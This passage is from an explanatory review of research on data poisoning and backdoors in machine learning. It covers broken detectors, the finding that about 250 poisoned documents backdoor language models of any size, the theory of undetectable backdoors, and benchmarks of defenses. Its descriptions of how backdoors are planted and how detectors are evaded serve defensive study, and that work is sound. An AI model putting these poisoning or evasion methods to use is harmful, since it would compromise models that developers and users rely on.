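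Such backdoors can still be detected. Tang and colleagues' detector, SCAn, uses statistics from all the classes to check whether the responses in any one class look like a mixture of two groups. At the same 95% setting, it falsely flagged 0.15% of clean traffic-sign classes. It needs a small set of clean images, and with clean data amounting to 1% of the training set, it began to miss infected classes when there were eight or more triggers. The team also used a month of computation to search for a trigger that would evade SCAn and found none. That is encouraging, but it was a single search by the people who designed the defense.

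The third attack comes from *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* by Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), who tested two scanners on seven tasks. Neither scanner detected any of the backdoors. The survey identifies the scanners as Neural Cleanse and ABS, which stimulates individual neurons to find any that a trigger controls. Both relied on a trigger being foreign to the ordinary classes, which was not true of this attack. A later detector did catch this kind of backdoor. In a CIFAR-10 test described in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022), the infected class scored above the detection threshold and all the clean classes scored below it.

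Together, the three attacks broke six backdoor defenses. Most of the others in the survey are not in its table of broken defenses, but that may only be because nobody had designed an attack against them.

### Preset triggers and newer models

Cinà and colleagues also found that researchers had tested these four families of defenses mainly on triggers that the attacker picks in advance, such as a sticker. An attacker can instead compute the trigger by bilevel optimization. For such backdoors, the survey lists two papers on model inspection and one each on model sanitization, trigger reconstruction and test data sanitization. It lists none in these families for attacks that combine a computed trigger with correct labels.

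Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a standard test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor attack on vision encoders, networks that turn images into numerical descriptions for other models to use. Its detection test reconstructs a trigger for each class and looks for unusually small masks, using the same median-based statistic as Neural Cleanse did in 2019. Fine-tuning activates the backdoor, so a defender who inspects only the downloaded encoder may be checking too early.

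The method does not transfer directly to language models that write free text. Its outlier test compares every class with the others, but such a model can produce too many different answers to search for a trigger for each one. The search also adjusts colors in tiny steps, whereas a written trigger consists of whole words or pieces of words. A defender could still look for a small addition to the input that reliably forces a particular output, but would need another way to decide which outputs to test.

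## The open problems the survey names

Cinà and colleagues finish with four open problems. They want researchers to study more realistic attackers, find ways to produce strong attacks with less computation, test defenses more rigorously, and design defenses that work against more than one attack.

### How much data an attacker can control

Some attacks in the survey assume an implausibly powerful attacker. Two clean-label attacks that lower a deep network's overall accuracy require control of almost the entire training set, and the survey's authors remark that success is unsurprising with that much control. Some targeted attacks assume that the attacker has the exact image the model will later misread. Their designers compute the poison for that image and then test it on the same one. These attacks might fail on a real road, because a camera never takes quite the same picture of a stop sign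 twice.

Such assumptions are useful for worst-case tests, but they reveal little about the risk to a working system. The real incidents that Cinà and colleagues cite were much cruder. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, for example, learned offensive statements from the people who talked to it.

The survey recommends studying attackers who control only a small part of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that this part can be tiny for language models. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after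 the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest model, which had 13 billion parameters. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. In the survey's table of attacks, a small amount of poison means anything up to 10% of the training set. Even 1% would have meant about 1.5 million poisoned documents for the 13-billion-parameter model.

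Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a safe assistant. In a separate experiment with a trigger that switched the model from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

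These results strengthen the case for testing defenses against very small amounts of poison. But they concern backdoors, and do not show whether an attacker who can poison only a little data could lower a large network's overall accuracy.

### The cost of computing strong attacks

The survey's scalability problem concerns the computation required for attacks rather than defenses. Testing a defense only on weak attacks can make it look better than it is, and the strongest attacks are often bilevel ones, which account for how the victim will train. When the victim trains a network from scratch, feature collision fails, and the survey describes bilevel methods as the only effective option for targeted poisoning.

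To improve the poison, the attacker needs to know how a small change in it would alter the trained model. At the end of training, the gradient of the training loss 𝓛 with respect to the parameters θ is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to the poison δ gives the change in the trained parameters θ*, and from it the change in the attacker's objective L:

$$\frac{dL}{d\delta}=-\,\nabla_\theta L^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta},\qquad H=\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}$$

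The matrix H has one row and one column for every parameter. For a network with a million parameters, H therefore has 10¹² entries, which take up about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Doubling the number of parameters quadruples the memory required.

Attackers can avoid storing H by computing only its products with vectors, but Cinà and colleagues consider this too slow for modern networks. Other shortcuts don't compute the exact gradient. For example, Geiping and colleagues alter images so that training on them pushes the parameters in roughly the direction that would make the model misclassify the target. Cinà and colleagues also suggest borrowing from research on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, because tuning them is also a bilevel problem.

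The gibberish attack on language models needed no optimization, so poisoning does not always require heavy computation. But a filter that looks for nonsense might catch documents full of random tokens. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and others, also from 2025, that used optimization to teach a language model responses to prompts that never appeared in its training data. Filtering the data may not be enough to stop such an attack.

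### Which defenses attackers have broken

Cinà and colleagues found no coherent benchmark for defenses. They call for one, as well as for testing guidelines and more adaptive attacks. They also suggest automatic checks to detect when an attack fails because of a mistake in the test rather than because the defense works.

The survey's table of adaptive attacks contains eight broken defenses. The table below shows how many belong to each family, alongside the number of defenses the survey lists in that family.

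| Family | Defenses listed | Broken | Names of the broken defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | 11 | 3 | Antidote, sphere and slab filters, spectral signatures |
| Robust training | 21 | 0 | |
| Model inspection | 10 | 1 | Activation clustering |
| Model sanitization | 10 | 0 | |
| Trigger reconstruction | 13 | 2 | Neural Cleanse, ABS |
| Test data sanitization | 10 | 2 | STRIP, SentiNet |

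Antidote, a 2009 method for protecting anomaly detectors, is not among the 11 defenses listed in its row, but it belongs there because Koh and colleagues attacked a filter based on the same idea.

Robust training is the largest family of defenses, and the table lists none of them as broken. This is more because the list of attacks is short than because the defenses are strong. Elsewhere in the survey, Cinà and colleagues mention a successful attack on differentially private training, which they count as robust training, but they leave that attack out of the table. The table lists no broken model sanitization defenses either, although the two repair methods that Tang and colleagues tried barely weakened their backdoor. It has no entries for defenses against targeted poisoning.

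### What theory rules out

Cinà and his coauthors hope for more impossibility results, which would show what no defense can achieve. They cite three theoretical papers, all with restrictive assumptions.

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied attacks on one group within a dataset. They model n training examples as a mixture of k groups and consider learners whose decisions about a group depend only on that group's examples. They prove that an attacker never needs to add more than n/k examples to have a better than even chance of changing such a learner's output. With 10,000 examples in 100 groups, 100 poisoned examples are enough. Roughly speaking, the smallest group has at most n/k examples, so the attacker can match each of them with a contradictory one, and nothing in the data then shows which are genuine.

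The theorem proves less than the survey claims, which is that nobody can defend against attacks on only a fraction of the data. It does not cover learners that also use evidence from other groups, and it assumes that no person checks the data. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that a diverse, carefully labeled validation set might reveal the attack.

Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, found a limit on attackers instead. Their "memorization capacity" is the largest number of separate sets of unusual inputs to which a type of model could assign any combination of labels while still classifying ordinary inputs correctly. No backdoor attack can succeed if this number is zero for the inputs that the attacker's triggers can produce, but a successful attack exists if it is at least one.

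Suppose all ordinary data lie on a flat sheet in three-dimensional space, and the model separates two classes with a plane. If an attacker's trigger lifts points off the sheet, the model can tilt its plane to misclassify them without changing any label on the sheet. If ordinary data instead fill a solid convex region, and triggers cannot move a point outside it, the capacity is zero because any tilt would misclassify some ordinary points.

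The proof assumes two classes, a model type that can classify the clean data perfectly, and training that minimizes the number of errors. Deep networks can memorize even randomly labeled data, so they are unlikely to have zero capacity. Where an attack is possible, Manoj and Blum show that it is enough to have a number of poisoned examples on the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H)+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

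VC(𝓗) is a standard measure of how flexible the type of model is, δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether, and ε_adv is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail. The formula does not include the amount of clean data, which fits what Souly and colleagues later found. But its value grows with the model's flexibility, whereas in their experiments about 250 documents were enough at every model size.

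Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, consider a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. They prove that for two simple kinds of model, one of them a network with a single hidden layer, the company can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect, even if the customer can examine the whole model and the training data. The company follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems, including some used in cryptography, have no efficient solution. A different construction, based on digital signatures, works for any model, though it guarantees secrecy only from people who can query the model but not inspect it.

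Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably be detectable. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved a related result for attackers whose secret rule for recognizing triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training installs the backdoor, the model has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labeled examples and full access to the model can recover the rule by running the same training.

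In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to recover. But the defender needs labeled examples of the trigger, which may be hard to get before an attack. The proof also does not cover attackers who optimize the poisoned inputs or write the backdoor directly into the model's parameters.

### Defenses that work against only some attacks

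By the survey's count, researchers had tested around fifty defenses on patch triggers, such as stickers, but only eleven on semantic triggers, such as sunglasses. Those eleven entries come from nine papers, two of which appear in two families of defenses. The authors estimate that roughly one defense in six had been tested on more than one kind of trigger, but they name 16 such defenses, which is closer to one in five.

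Researchers who all use the same few attacks may develop defenses that work only against those attacks. Fixing one weakness can also worsen another. The survey cites experiments in which evasion attacks, which alter inputs only after training, tended to work less well on models where backdoors worked better, and vice versa.

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge") and found that the problem had persisted. Nearly all the papers came from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The five most commonly used attacks all dated from 2021 or earlier.

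Adaptive testing was more common than the survey's short table might suggest. Researchers gave some consideration to an adaptive attacker for about 58% of the defenses, with a higher share at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). This count, by Abad and colleagues, contradicts the claim in their introduction that researchers almost never run such tests. It does not show how strong the attacks were, and it comes from papers in which researchers assessed their own defenses.

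Abad and colleagues also ran about 3,000 experiments with 15 defenses, five attacks and four types of network. On ImageNet-1K, only Metasift, which tries to find a clean subset of a poisoned dataset, kept both clean accuracy high (about 66% to 80%) and attack success near zero. Metasift did badly on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The table shows average results on that dataset for Metasift and four other defenses.

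| Defense | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 1% poison | Attack success, 1% poison | Attack success, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.3% | 22.7% | 68.3% |
| Spectral signatures | 69.1% | 57.9% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 40.2% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 64.5% | 33.2% | 25.0% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 64.8% | 36.7% | 20.7% |

I-BAU and NAD repair a trained model, while PDB plants the defender's own backdoor during training to override the attacker's. NAD and PDB did comparatively well here, but PDB did not run successfully on ImageNet-1K. NAD, I-BAU and a third defense, ABL, lost much of their clean accuracy on that dataset. The survey names these three among the few defenses tested on several kinds of trigger, so testing a defense on varied triggers does not ensure that it will work on a harder dataset.

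One of the five attacks, Narcissus, is a clean-label attack with an optimized trigger, a combination the survey had found almost untested. Neural Cleanse and two newer detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed successful Narcissus attacks. On CIFAR-100, the defenses that were best at blocking Narcissus reduced clean accuracy to below 10%.

Running time also matters, though the survey does not list it among its open problems. Several defenses did not finish within ten hours, and only about 5% of the 183 papers reported running times. Attack success also varied widely by chance for more than half of the defenses over ten repetitions of one BadNets test.

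Abad and colleagues experimented only on images and used each defense's default settings, which probably made some defenses look worse than they are. But they did not tailor any of the five attacks to the defense it faced, so a determined attacker might do better.

### Ordinary security measures

Cinà and colleagues ask in the subtitle of their 2024 article whether machine learning is secure against poisoning yet, and they answer that "we are not there yet". They consider the evaluation of defenses the most pressing problem. They argue that because there are so few adaptive attacks, nobody knows the limits of existing defenses well enough to judge whether or how to use them in practice.

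Cinà and his coauthors recommend combining these defenses with three older security practices. Access control lets only trusted people change or approve training data. Varying when and where data is collected also makes it harder for an attacker to supply much of it. Monitoring helps the defender notice an attack early and find the weakness behind it. Audit trails record who contributed or changed which data, so the defender can later identify and exclude malicious users.

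None of these practices requires the defender to guess what the poison or the trigger looks like. But access control works only if the defender can decide who contributes data. A developer who trains a language model on public web pages cannot do that, but can still record where each document came from and, if a source turns out to be malicious, remove it before retraining.
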